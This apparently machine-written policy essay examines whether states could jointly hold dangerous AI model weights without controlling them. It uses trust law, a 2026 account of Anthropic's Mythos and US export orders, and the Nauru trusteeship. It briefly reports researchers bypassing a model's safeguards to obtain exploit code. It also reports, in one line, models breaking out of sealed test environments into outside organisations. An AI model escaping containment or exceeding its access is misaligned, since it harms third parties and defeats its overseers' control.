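# International custody of dangerous AI models and the difference between holding and controlling them

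## What it means to hold a model, and how custody, trusteeship and control differ

International custody of a dangerous AI model would mean that a body of several states keeps the model safe and accounts for it, in place of the company or single state that made it. A dangerous model is one whose capabilities, for instance in cyberattack or biology, could do large-scale harm if someone misused it or contained it poorly. Custody means possessing something and keeping it safe, with a duty to account for it but no right to use it for oneself. States have made loosely comparable arrangements for uranium, gold, a virus and whole territories, and the holders had very different amounts of power.

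Companies and states both have drawbacks as holders of a dangerous model. A company answers to its owners and to whichever government has power over it, and a state that takes the model over acquires something close to a weapon. After the developer Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from general release in 2026, Ball asked in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* whether models that capable should remain under government control. If a model looks too dangerous for any one company or state to hold, a few states might hold it jointly, but it is unclear whether they could do so without controlling it. Nobody appears to have published a proposal for an international custodian that would keep a model and never run it. The literature review *International AI Institutions* sorts forty-nine proposed bodies into seven types, none of which is custody.

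### Weights, copies and running

The states would hold a set of files. A current AI model is a network of simple calculating units, and the strength of each connection between them is a number called a weight, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers when the model gets something wrong. A large model has hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), and no engineer writes them by hand. Researchers can sometimes find patterns in the weights that go with a particular input or output, but they cannot tell from the weights what the whole model will do. A custodian therefore cannot learn what a model is capable of by opening its files, the way a customs officer can find rifles by opening a crate. The custodian has to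 run the model, or trust someone who has run it.

The file is also small for what it contains. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the top open models (those whose developers publish the weights) at about one terabyte. An ordinary external drive can hold that much, and a ten-gigabit line can transfer it in under a quarter of an hour. A thief can take a perfect copy and leave the original in place, so nothing is missing afterwards. Once a developer has published weights, nobody can recall them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) compares such weights to encryption rather than to uranium-enriching centrifuges, and concludes that governments should focus on the hardware, which inspectors can physically check.

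Weights are easy to copy, which limits what a custodian can promise. Someone who shows an inspector a particular gold bar also shows that nobody else has that bar. A custodian of weights can use cryptographic methods to show that it still has a file matching a fingerprint from the day of deposit, without revealing the contents, though an auditor must check on that day that the file is the real model. No comparable method shows that there is no second copy. Barnett gives reasons to expect one. Developers train a frontier model by running many instances of it on different hardware, and they save checkpoints along the way, so copies exist before anyone considers handing the model over. The developer is also better placed than any outsider to extract another copy. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem, and argues that governments would do far better to prevent the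 training of such a model than to contain it afterwards.

That is a serious objection to custody of any kind. It is strongest for a model that its developer trained in the ordinary way and only later decided was dangerous. A state that planned for custody from the beginning could confine the weights to a handful of sites, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests, with security that other states can verify, including security against the sites' own staff. The same paper warns that protection against the most capable states could take many years to build. So for now a custodian could say with some confidence that it has the model, but with much less confidence that nobody else does.

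Storing a model's weights requires a disk. To run the model, one loads the weights into the memory of specialised chips, which combine them with the numbers that represent a request and compute an answer piece by piece. Only then can the model write code, search for a flaw in a bank's software or carry out a task. Someone who holds the weights may need little hardware to run them. By Barnett's figures, a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train but only a few to run. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes a similar judgement by Nevo and colleagues that in some cases, though not all, whoever acquires the weights can use the full model at a tiny fraction of the training cost. However, a handful of processors can serve only a handful of users. Access to chips would still be a real obstacle to harms that might require thousands of copies working together or very long computation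 on one problem.

Still, a body that stores weights in readable form but owns no suitable chips could rent some and run the model. If it refrains, it does so more because it has promised to or because others are watching than because it is unable.

Encryption can separate possessing a model's weights from being able to run them, since whoever has the encrypted file also needs the key. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one attempt, the Weight Custody Manifest of the firm OPAQUE, which ties weights to approved machines. The public demonstration used synthetic evidence and no real chips, so it gives little indication yet of how well the system would withstand a determined state. Somebody also has to keep the key, so encryption partly moves the custody problem from the weights to the key.

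California's 2025 act on frontier AI, of which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is an unofficial copy, treats storing a model and using it as separate matters. Under the act, a catastrophic risk may arise from a model's development, storage, use or deployment. A developer can therefore create a catastrophic risk, as the act defines it, merely by storing a dangerous model.

### Four ways of holding something for another

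Lawyers had worked out several ways for a person to hold what belongs to someone else long before AI models existed. Four of them cover most of the range from simple storage to governmental control.

The simplest kind of holder is a bailee, or custodian, such as a cloakroom attendant who must look after a coat and give it back. Under Articles 1915 and 1930 of the French Civil Code, a person who takes a thing on deposit must keep it and return it, and may not use it without the owner's express or presumed permission. The common law imposes a similar duty. In *Coggs v Bernard* (1703), an English court held a man liable for spilling brandy that he had agreed to move from one cellar to another, although nobody had paid him, because taking the goods into his hands was enough to create a duty of care. A custodian cannot keep some things properly without using them. A stable that boards a horse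 has to exercise it, so the owner's permission can usually be presumed. A dangerous model is more like the horse than the coat if someone has to run it, for example to test it or to find the flaws that it could exploit.

An escrow agent is a third party who receives a thing of value from one person, keeps it until a specified event occurs, and then passes it on to another (California Financial Code, section 17003). When a house is sold in California, for example, an escrow agent commonly holds the buyer's money until the seller has delivered the deed. The parties agree in advance on a release rule, which sets out when the agent must or may hand the thing over. The wording of that rule determines how much discretion the agent has. "When the land registry records the deed" leaves the agent nothing to decide, but under "when the model is safe to use" the agent would have to decide, as a judge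 would, what counts as safe and whether the model meets that standard.

A bare trustee is the legal owner of property but acts only on the instructions of the beneficiary, the person for whose benefit the trustee holds it. Many small investors hold shares this way. Their broker's nominee company appears on the share register and sells when the investor tells it to. Section 60 of the United Kingdom's Taxation of Chargeable Gains Act 1992 treats the acts of a nominee or bare trustee as the acts of the beneficiary. Under the rule in *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), an adult beneficiary with a full right to the property can end the trust and take the property.

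A bare trust may appeal to the states because the trustee holds title but has no discretion, but it requires a beneficiary who can give instructions. If the beneficiaries are five states, they can instruct the trustee, but the rule in *Saunders v Vautier* requires several beneficiaries to act together, so in a strict version each state has a veto. If the beneficiary is supposed to be humanity, nobody can give instructions on its behalf. The trustee then either does nothing or decides for itself what humanity would want, in which case it is no longer a bare trustee.

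A trustee has discretion over the assets he holds. Suppose a woman dies and leaves money for her young children, with her brother as trustee until they grow up. He chooses the investments, decides whether to pay for a school or a dentist, and answers to a court if he takes any for himself. In England and Wales, section 3 of the Trustee Act 2000 gives him by default the power to make any kind of investment that he could make if the money were his own. Under Article 2 of the 1985 Hague Convention on trusts, a trust exists when someone has placed assets "under the control of a trustee", who has both the power and the duty to manage, employ or dispose of them.

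Trusteeship normally includes control. The law limits the purposes for which a trustee may act, but the trustee still manages the property. A body that promises to hold a model "in trust for the world" has not promised to leave the model alone, and may even be obliged to use it. A trustee who leaves children's money idle for ten years can be liable for the growth they missed. By the same reasoning, a trustee of a model that could find dangerous flaws in hospital software might have a duty to the beneficiaries to run the model. People who want a holder that does nothing with the model want custody, or a bare trust with strict instructions, and should probably avoid the word "trustee" unless they say which kind they mean.

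### Six questions about any holder

Separate powers are a better guide to who can do what than legal labels, partly because treaties and companies use the labels loosely. The following six powers apply to a store of gold or a freezer of virus samples as well as to a model file.

1. **Who possesses the thing?** For weights this means everyone who has a copy, encrypted or not, and the honest answer may include people whom nobody knows about.
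2. **Who can block its use?** A party may be able to stop others from using a thing that it could never use itself. A guard at a gate has this power, and so does a person who keeps one of two keys.
3. **Who can use it?** For a model, that takes readable weights, chips and staff who know how to operate them. A customer who sends requests to a company's servers uses the model too, in a thinner sense, on whatever terms the company sets.
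4. **Who can alter it?** Further training, which engineers call fine-tuning, changes a model's behaviour at little cost. According to Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*, anyone with the weights can train away the safeguards, and well-meaning users sometimes weaken them by accident without noticing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) contemplates sending a shared model to licensed holders in several countries, and would monitor them for dangerous fine-tuning as well as for copying.
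5. **Who decides on release or access?** These are two decisions, and the difference is large. Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* describes how a closed model stays on its provider's servers, where users send data and get answers back. The provider can end that access tomorrow. A party that hands over the weights has given away use, alteration and further copying in one act.
6. **Who can destroy it?** *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) looks at how the United States might back a promise of restraint in AI by placing resources, not weights, in escrow. One difficulty it raises is that a party with powerful AI might be able to steal the resources back, and a possible answer is that whoever controls the escrow might destroy them as soon as it notices. With weights this defence is much weaker. A holder can erase its own copy in seconds, and cannot convince anybody that it erased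 the last one.

The answers below describe roughly what the law permits each of the four kinds of holder to do. Contracts and trust deeds can change most of them.

| Holder | Possesses? | May block use? | May use? | May alter? | Decides on release? | May destroy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bailee or custodian | Yes | No, must return it | Only if the owner permits | No | No, the owner does | No |
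| Escrow agent | Yes | Yes, until the condition occurs | No | No | Only whether the condition has occurred | No |
| Bare trustee | Yes, with title | No | On instruction | On instruction | No, the beneficiary does | On instruction |
| Trustee with discretion | Yes, with title | Yes | Yes, for the beneficiaries | Yes | Yes, within the terms of the trust | Seldom, but may sell |

### What a holder may do and what it can do

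The table shows what each holder is allowed to do, which may differ from what the holder is able to do. Operational control is the practical ability to use a thing and direct what it does, whether or not the law allows it. A cloakroom attendant, for example, has no right to wear the coats, but only honesty and the risk of being caught prevent it. With most deposited goods this distinction causes little trouble, because misuse leaves traces or wears the goods out. Running a model, however, does not change its file, so a custodian could use the model for its own purposes and still return exactly the same file.

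California's act reflects the same worry on a small scale. It requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by outsiders and by their own people. The legislators evidently thought that insiders might change or transfer weights without the authority to do so.

A body can also have authority over a model without the ability to use it. A council of states might have the undisputed right to order a model's release and find that the technicians with the key refuse, or that police have sealed the building. Any store of weights is on some state's territory, and that host state can enforce its law there with its police, whatever the treaty provides. A treaty can make the premises inviolable, as treaties do for embassies, but this removes only the host state's legal right to interfere, and the host will be deterred only so far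 as it fears the consequences. Each of the six questions therefore needs two answers, one about authority and one about ability, and where they differ, the answer about ability is the safer guide to what would happen in a crisis.

### Why blocking is a form of control

Blocking power is the ability to prevent others from using something without being able to use it oneself. At many banks, a safe-deposit box opens only with both the customer's key and the bank's. The bank cannot open the box alone, but it can stop the customer from opening it by withholding its key. Blocking can also be done from a distance. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* treats the 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's model Fable 5 as proof that Washington can switch off the most powerful models overnight, although the weights belonged to the company.

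The closest published proposal to an international custodian is what *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls model locking. Chips encrypt the weights during training, and the model cannot be used outside authorised environments until an oversight body grants a key. That body could be a national regulator, a treaty organisation or a consortium of safety evaluators. It would not need to possess the weights to exercise this control.

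A body whose only power is a veto usually controls as well as holds, because it can attach conditions to its approval. In 1978 the political economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published a model of public spending that voters must approve, and a version of it illustrates this with a few numbers.

The possible uses of a dangerous model can be placed on a scale from 0, where nobody runs it, to 10, where its users run it without limits. The users want 10. The keeper of the key wants 3, perhaps the level at which the users search only their own software for flaws, and prefers outcomes closer to 3. If the keeper refuses a request, the result is 0, so it will accept anything up to 6, which is as far from 3 as 0 is. The users know this and ask for 6. The keeper cannot run the model, yet it has moved the outcome from 10 to 6. If the keeper can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it chooses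 how the model is used, because it can offer 3 and the users will accept that over 0.

The same arithmetic shows the limits of this power. A keeper whose own preference is 5 or more will accept 10 rather than 0, so if it can only approve or refuse requests, its veto changes nothing. A second copy weakens the keeper more. Suppose one of the users has kept a copy and enough chips to run it at level 8, whatever the keeper decides. Refusal then leads to 8 instead of 0, and the keeper cannot hold the users below 8. The power to block use of the weights is about as strong as the keeper's assurance that no other copies exist, and Barnett's argument about deletion suggests that this assurance may be weak.

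The same problem arises in merger law. The European Commission's 2008 notice on which mergers it reviews recognises "negative" control, where a single shareholder can veto a company's strategic decisions but cannot impose any. A right to block the budget, the business plan or the appointment of senior managers normally confers control, but a right to block the company's winding-up or a change to its statutes normally does not, because it protects an investor's stake without affecting the daily business. The distinction applies fairly well to models. A state that could veto only the destruction of the weights, or their transfer to outsiders, would resemble the protected investor. A state that could veto each run of the model would share control of it, as would a state with an indispensable part of an encryption key split between several holders.

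## Claude Mythos in 2026: a company holds the model and a government decides who may use it

In 2026 Anthropic held a dangerous model it had trained and chose who could use it, until the United States government overruled that choice. No international body was involved, so the case gives a fair idea of what happens by default when a company trains such a model and does not publish the weights.

### From April to July

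On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a new model that it did not plan to make generally available because the model was too good at breaking into software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had often written code to exploit them without human help. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

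The same skill helps the people who repair software, so Anthropic gave selected defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Twelve organisations launched it, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic itself, and over forty others that build or maintain critical software could also use the model. Anthropic did not have to hand over the weights, because the partners sent requests to the model through Anthropic's service or the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

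The White House tried to influence which organisations could use Mythos before it had issued any formal order. In late April Anthropic wanted to add about 70 companies, and the administration told Anthropic it opposed the plan, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, which relays an anonymous official's account to Bloomberg. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says this followed several weeks of work with its partners and the US government, so the administration may have dropped its objection.

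The announcement named no European body. A day earlier, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) had reported that the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would join. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that NATO had also received access. It is unclear how much ENISA could do with the model in June. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), an AFP story, reported only in September that the agency had gained access to the successor model and was testing it.

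Anthropic released that successor on 9 June in two versions with the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners with fewer. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick informed Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, 2026, reprinted from Bloomberg).

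The order applied to foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but Anthropic shut out everyone. Accounts differ on who lost access, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, is explicit on both points. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts the time to comply at roughly ninety minutes. American customers therefore lost two models that their government had not forbidden them to use. Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) reported that the older Mythos Preview remained available to some early users, among them the technology firm Cisco and the security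 firm Dragos, though ENISA was cut off.

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published in Dawn. By Anthropic's account, the order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested several weaker models and found that all could write the same code. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the government did not publish a case of its own.

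Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to go to organisations on a list attached to a second letter, and to their foreign employees, while the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. He withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and on 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide but Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to readmit the other Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones, but it was still coordinating their return with the government.

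### Access rules since then

Anthropic has since replaced invitations with applications. From 6 October security teams could apply to an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three tiers, and existing Glasswing members moved into one of them. An organisation's tier determines which security tasks it may use the model for, according to The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026), a report on a Jaipur software firm that announced its admission in November. Anthropic released the newest version, Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Business customers outside the programme can use it only through a product that scans code for flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). By 1 December Anthropic had also opened Mythos 5.2 to approved security teams in the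 American public sector, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *Path to Astra* it classed the model as its first at the "Critical" level for cyberattack, the top level of its safety framework. The version on general sale refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions. OpenAI set these limits itself. In June, by contrast, it had released an earlier model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

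### Who had which power

The table applies the six questions to Mythos 5 and its underlying model.

| Power | Anthropic | United States government | Admitted organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possess the weights | Yes | No sign of a copy | No |
| Block use | Yes, by switching off access | Yes, by requiring a licence | No |
| Use the model | Yes | As a tester, later also as a customer | Yes, by sending requests |
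| Alter it | Yes | No, but it could press for stronger safeguards | No |
| Decide on access | Yes, unless overruled | Could forbid access, and approved a list in June | No |
| Destroy the weights | Yes | Not under the June order | No |

US officials could not have turned the model off themselves, and the order did not require Anthropic to hand over the weights. They had power because the company was on American territory and obeyed within hours, even though it thought the order was mistaken.

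Blocking access through another organization is imprecise, however. The government wanted to exclude foreigners but ended up excluding Americans as well, because Anthropic could not tell them apart. An international body that could only send orders to a developer would have the same problem, since it could distinguish between users only as finely as the developer's systems allowed.

The case also shows that what a model can do for its users depends partly on who controls the software around it. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 behave differently because of safeguards that include classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and stop the main model from answering. After the Amazon report, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Harmless programming requests now trigger the safeguards more often.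 Anthropic could make this change without altering the model's weights, so a custodian that compared only the file's fingerprint would have found no difference.

The government also got concessions in return for lifting its block. Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, according to a letter from Lutnick that Reuters saw and DW summarised. The company also publicly committed to give government evaluators earlier access to important new models, assign staff to work with them and set aside computing power for their tests. Some of this continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation, so it is hard to say how much resulted from the shutdown. Still, the June order had named two models and the terms for ending it also covered future ones, which shows how bargaining can turn a veto into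 partial control.

Nobody had agreed on a release rule in advance. The order was to last "until further notice", and Anthropic could not tell from it what would satisfy the government. After withdrawing the controls, Lutnick kept the option of reimposing them if circumstances changed or the company failed to meet its commitments. Similar terms would give an escrow agent almost unlimited discretion.

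### Whether using a model at a distance counts as an export

The government's practical power was clear in June, but its legal authority was less clear. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company in confidence that it now needs a licence for something. Bloomberg published the letter four days later. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether this kind of letter fitted the case.

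Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But a person who sends a question to Fable 5 never sees the weights or the source code. The Commerce Department's export bureau had explained in 2016 that merely potential access, which reveals nothing of the underlying technology, is not a release, and it had treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The government's best reply is probably that users can distill a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. If this can reproduce much of the original model's ability, access starts to look like a slow transfer. The essay argues that this reply is weak, because the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country exclude compiled software, even though engineers can sometimes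 work back from it to the source code.

A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before Lutnick withdrew it. In November the export bureau announced controls on remote access to advanced chips and servers, though not to models, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had earlier advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its rules. The bureau had also supported a bill to extend its powers over remote access.

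An international custodian on American soil would have less room to argue than Anthropic's customers had, because its staff would handle the weights themselves, and the Harvard essay accepts that access to weights is probably a release of technology. Most of the staff would presumably be foreign nationals, so the host state could require a licence before they did their jobs, unless a treaty or statute exempted them.

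### Objections to both gatekeepers

Anthropic's decision in April had support outside the company. The programmer Simon Willison titled his post *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, published the same month, also treats the choice as reasonable but objects that it was Anthropic's alone. No regulator could have required it, and the next company with such a model might sell it to everybody or publish the weights. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to reduce serious risks but does not specify by how much or how to measure the reduction. The article therefore argues that regulators should be able to test a model before release and stop the release if the expected harm passes a set threshold.

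The same article argued that no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing Mythos widely. The June order showed that the United States government, at least, could have. But the government overrode the company without the kind of published standard the article called for, so the order does little to address the article's complaint. Anthropic made much the same criticism. It supports a government power to block unsafe deployments if a statute sets out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts, and it argued that the June order met none of these conditions.

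The order left developers and their customers worried about the government's readiness to intervene, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). One cabinet secretary could therefore decide which companies worldwide were allowed to use Mythos 5 to search their own software for flaws.

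This government also had interests beyond safety when it decided who could use the model. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Defense Department had called the company a supply-chain risk, after Anthropic refused to allow its models in fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, describes that dispute alongside the export controls. The dispute does not prove that the June order was a reprisal, but it does show that the government wanted to use Anthropic's models for purposes the company had refused to allow.

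States without such a model need both the company and the government to approve their access. In *Access is Not Safety*, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey describe Europe's strongest cyber capability as something that a private company grants and a foreign government licenses and can revoke. They conclude that mid-sized states should form a partnership to build their own models. They date Europe's access to Mythos 5 to 2 June, a week before Anthropic released that model, but the error does not affect their argument about dependence. Their remedy would give the members a model that Washington could not switch off in the same way. It would also create another holder of a possibly dangerous model, and the members would have to answer the same six questions about it.

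### The developer as custodian

There is still a good case for leaving the weights with the company that trained them. The developer already has copies, and no outsider can verify that it has deleted them, so transferring them to a new custodian would probably add a holder rather than replace one. The developer also employs the people who know the model. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. A new international body could not do that because it would have no other AI teams to draw on.

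Speed is perhaps the strongest argument. Anthropic shut down both models the evening the order arrived, and within eighteen days it had reproduced the Amazon findings, compared them with other models' results and trained the new classifier. A council of five states might take that long just to agree on who should investigate. It could delegate emergencies to its technical staff, but they would then have much of the discretion that people object to in a company.

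Liability is only a limited reason to leave a model with a company rather than an international organisation. Someone harmed by a company's carelessness can sue it, whereas international organisations usually have immunity in national courts. But few laws were written for this situation. California's 2025 act requires developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks and does not let the state halt a release. According to Just Security, an earlier California bill would have let the attorney general sue for damages when a model caused catastrophic harm, but the governor vetoed it. Damages would also be a poor remedy if an attack cost more than the company could pay.

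But the developer also has an interest in selling what it holds. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it did not yet have safeguards good enough to release Mythos-level capabilities to the public, and that it knew of no other developer that did. A week later it put Fable 5 on general sale. The statement and the release may be compatible, because Fable's safeguards are deliberately crude and block much harmless security work along with the dangerous kind. Government and private testers had also spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards before the launch. But Anthropic both set the condition for release and decided that Fable 5 met it.

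Expertise also does not guarantee that a company can keep its models secure. Within weeks of the April announcement, there were reports that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos. In July, Anthropic found that its models had broken into three outside organisations from test environments that should have been sealed.

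## Mandates and trust territories: trustees that governed

Neither Anthropic nor the US government had to account to other states for how it handled Mythos. After the First World War, states created a system that required this kind of accountability for whole territories, and they rebuilt it after the Second. The trustees held each territory for the benefit of its inhabitants and reported every year to an international body. They also governed the territories, so the system never separated custody from control. But three states jointly held one small Pacific island, and that arrangement is probably the closest precedent for a few states holding a model in trust.

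### How the system worked

At the Paris peace conference of 1919, several of the victors wanted to annex the German colonies their troops had occupied, but US President Woodrow Wilson opposed annexation. The compromise was the mandate, under which a state governed a territory on behalf of the League of Nations, a new organisation of states for keeping the peace. *Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations*, part of the League's founding treaty, described the well-being and development of the inhabitants as "a sacred trust of civilization".

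Under a mandate, the trustee could be anything from an adviser to something close to an owner, depending on the territory. In some former Ottoman lands, it was meant only to advise and assist until the new nation could stand alone. In central Africa, it ran the administration but could not build military bases or tolerate a slave trade. In South West Africa and certain Pacific islands, it could govern under its own laws, as if the territory were part of its own country.

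Each trustee sent an annual report to the League's Council, and a permanent commission examined the reports and advised the Council. The Covenant did not provide for visits or for complaints from the inhabitants. The League added a procedure for petitions in 1923, but the inhabitants had to send them through the government they were complaining about.

The United Nations replaced mandates with trusteeship in 1945. Under Chapter XII of the United Nations Charter, the states directly concerned agreed on terms for each territory, and the General Assembly, where every member has a vote, approved them. Each agreement named an administering authority. Article 81 allowed this authority to be "one or more states or the Organization itself", but the UN never administered a trust territory, and only Nauru was administered by more than one state.

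Supervision became stronger, at least on paper. *Chapter XIII* of the Charter created a Trusteeship Council, which drew up a questionnaire for the annual reports, accepted petitions and sent missions to the territories. But the Council had to agree the dates of its visits with the trustee, and half of its seats went to states that were trustees. Advance notice would matter more for a model than it did for a territory, because a custodian could stop an unauthorised run and erase a spare copy of the weights in minutes, while a government cannot hide a mine before the visitors arrive.

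### Nauru: three trustees and one administrator

Nauru is an island of about 21 square kilometres that once had rich deposits of phosphate, a raw material for fertiliser. Australian troops took it from Germany in 1914. Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom all wanted the phosphate for their farmers, and in July 1919 they agreed how to run the island and share this phosphate, its main asset. They accepted a duty to the islanders only in December 1920, when the League granted the mandate to the British king, who was also king of Australia and New Zealand.

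Nauru later sued Australia, and the International Court of Justice's *Certain Phosphate Lands in Nauru (Nauru v. Australia)* (1992) describes how the arrangement worked. Under the 1919 agreement, Australia appointed the first Administrator for five years, and the three governments were then to decide how to fill the post, but Australia appointed every Administrator. The Administrator took instructions only from the government that had appointed him. Only that government could reject his ordinances, while the other two received copies for information.

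The 1947 UN trusteeship agreement for Nauru named Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom as the joint authority, but gave Australia full powers of legislation, administration and jurisdiction until the three governments agreed otherwise. The other two therefore could not replace Australia without its consent. If five states chose one member to run a storage site for model weights, they would have the same problem unless their treaty set a fixed term or barred the operator from voting on its successor.

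The three governments shared control of the phosphate more evenly. A board of three British Phosphate Commissioners, one from each government, held title to the deposits and the mining equipment. It had to supply the three countries' farms first, at close to cost, and could sell to others or charge market prices only as an exception. The board held any surplus "in trust" for the three governments, and most of the phosphate money went through this trust rather than the one for the islanders.

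The low price mattered because it kept profits small. The islanders received royalties, which Nauru later called inadequate, while much of the benefit went to farmers in the trustee countries as cheap fertiliser. States that jointly held a model could similarly benefit without taking any money, by giving their own agencies early or cheap access to its output, and still describe the body as non-profit.

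Mining left the land unusable. In 1965 the islanders' elected council told a UN visiting mission that the island must be fully restored. The mission reported that it lacked the expertise to make a recommendation, and the Trusteeship Council took note of the report. In December 1965 the General Assembly asked the trustees to take immediate steps to restore the island, and a year later it repeated the request, this time "irrespective of the cost involved". The trustees had meanwhile commissioned a study. In 1967 Liberia proposed that the Trusteeship Council hold the trustees responsible for restoring the land at their own expense, but the Council did not adopt the proposal and expressed an "earnest hope" that the two sides would agree.

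They did not agree, and Nauru became independent on 31 January 1968 with the question unresolved. Its leaders had already agreed to buy the mining equipment from the three governments. They accepted responsibility for land mined after 1 July 1967 because they received the net proceeds from that date. After independence Nauru mined much of what was left, so the trustees did not cause all of the damage to the island.

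The visiting mission could at least see the worked-out land, even if it could not say what restoring the land would involve. Inspectors without technical training who examined a model would see only locked cabinets and a log that somebody else had written.

The table applies the six questions to Nauru as it was before 1967.

| Power | Australia | United Kingdom and New Zealand | United Nations | Nauruans |
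|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possess the island | Yes, through its Administrator | Only a share in the phosphate board | No | Lived there, but the board had title to the phosphate |
| Block its use | Yes | Perhaps, through their seats on the board | No, it could only recommend | No |
| Use it | Yes, for cheap phosphate | Yes, for cheap phosphate | No | Received royalties |
| Alter it | Yes, by law and by mining | By mining | No | Only through limited self-government |
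| Decide on release | Yes, together with the UN | Yes, together with the UN | Yes, with the trustees' agreement | Could ask for it |
| Destroy it | In part, by mining | In part, by mining | No | No |

### Who pays when one member operates

In May 1989, Nauru sued only Australia. It claimed, among other things, that Australia had broken the trusteeship agreement and should pay for the land mined before July 1967. Australia raised several objections before the Court could consider the claim itself, and one is directly relevant to any joint custodian.

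Australia argued that Nauru's real complaint was against the three governments together. The International Court of Justice can judge a state only with that state's consent, and neither Britain nor New Zealand had consented in this case. Australia relied on the Monetary Gold judgment of 1954, in which the Court had declined to rule because it would first have had to decide whether an absent state had done wrong.

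The International Court of Justice rejected the objection by nine votes to four, with its president among the dissenters. It held that the joint authority had no legal personality apart from the three states. Australia had its own duties under the agreement and had played "a very special role" in running the island. A ruling against Australia might affect the legal position of the other two states, but the Court could reach it without making any finding about them.

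So a group of states cannot necessarily protect its operator by arguing that the other states shared responsibility. The states could avoid this by making the custodian an organisation with its own legal personality. But only states can be parties to cases before the International Court of Justice, so if the organisation also had immunity in national courts, someone harmed by a leaked model might have nobody to sue.

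Even if no separate organisation is involved, a claimant may be unable to have its case heard. The International Court of Justice can hear a case against a state only if that state has accepted its jurisdiction, and the United Kingdom is the only permanent member of the UN Security Council that now accepts it in general terms.

The Court left open how much Australia might owe. If liability were joint and several, any one of the three states could owe compensation for all the damage, and a member that had only received copies of the paperwork might have to pay for the operator's mistakes. If each state owed only its share, Nauru would have to pursue each one separately, including any that refused to appear. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts general rules of international law, settled part of the matter in 2001. Under its articles, an injured state may hold each responsible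 state to account but may not recover more than it lost.

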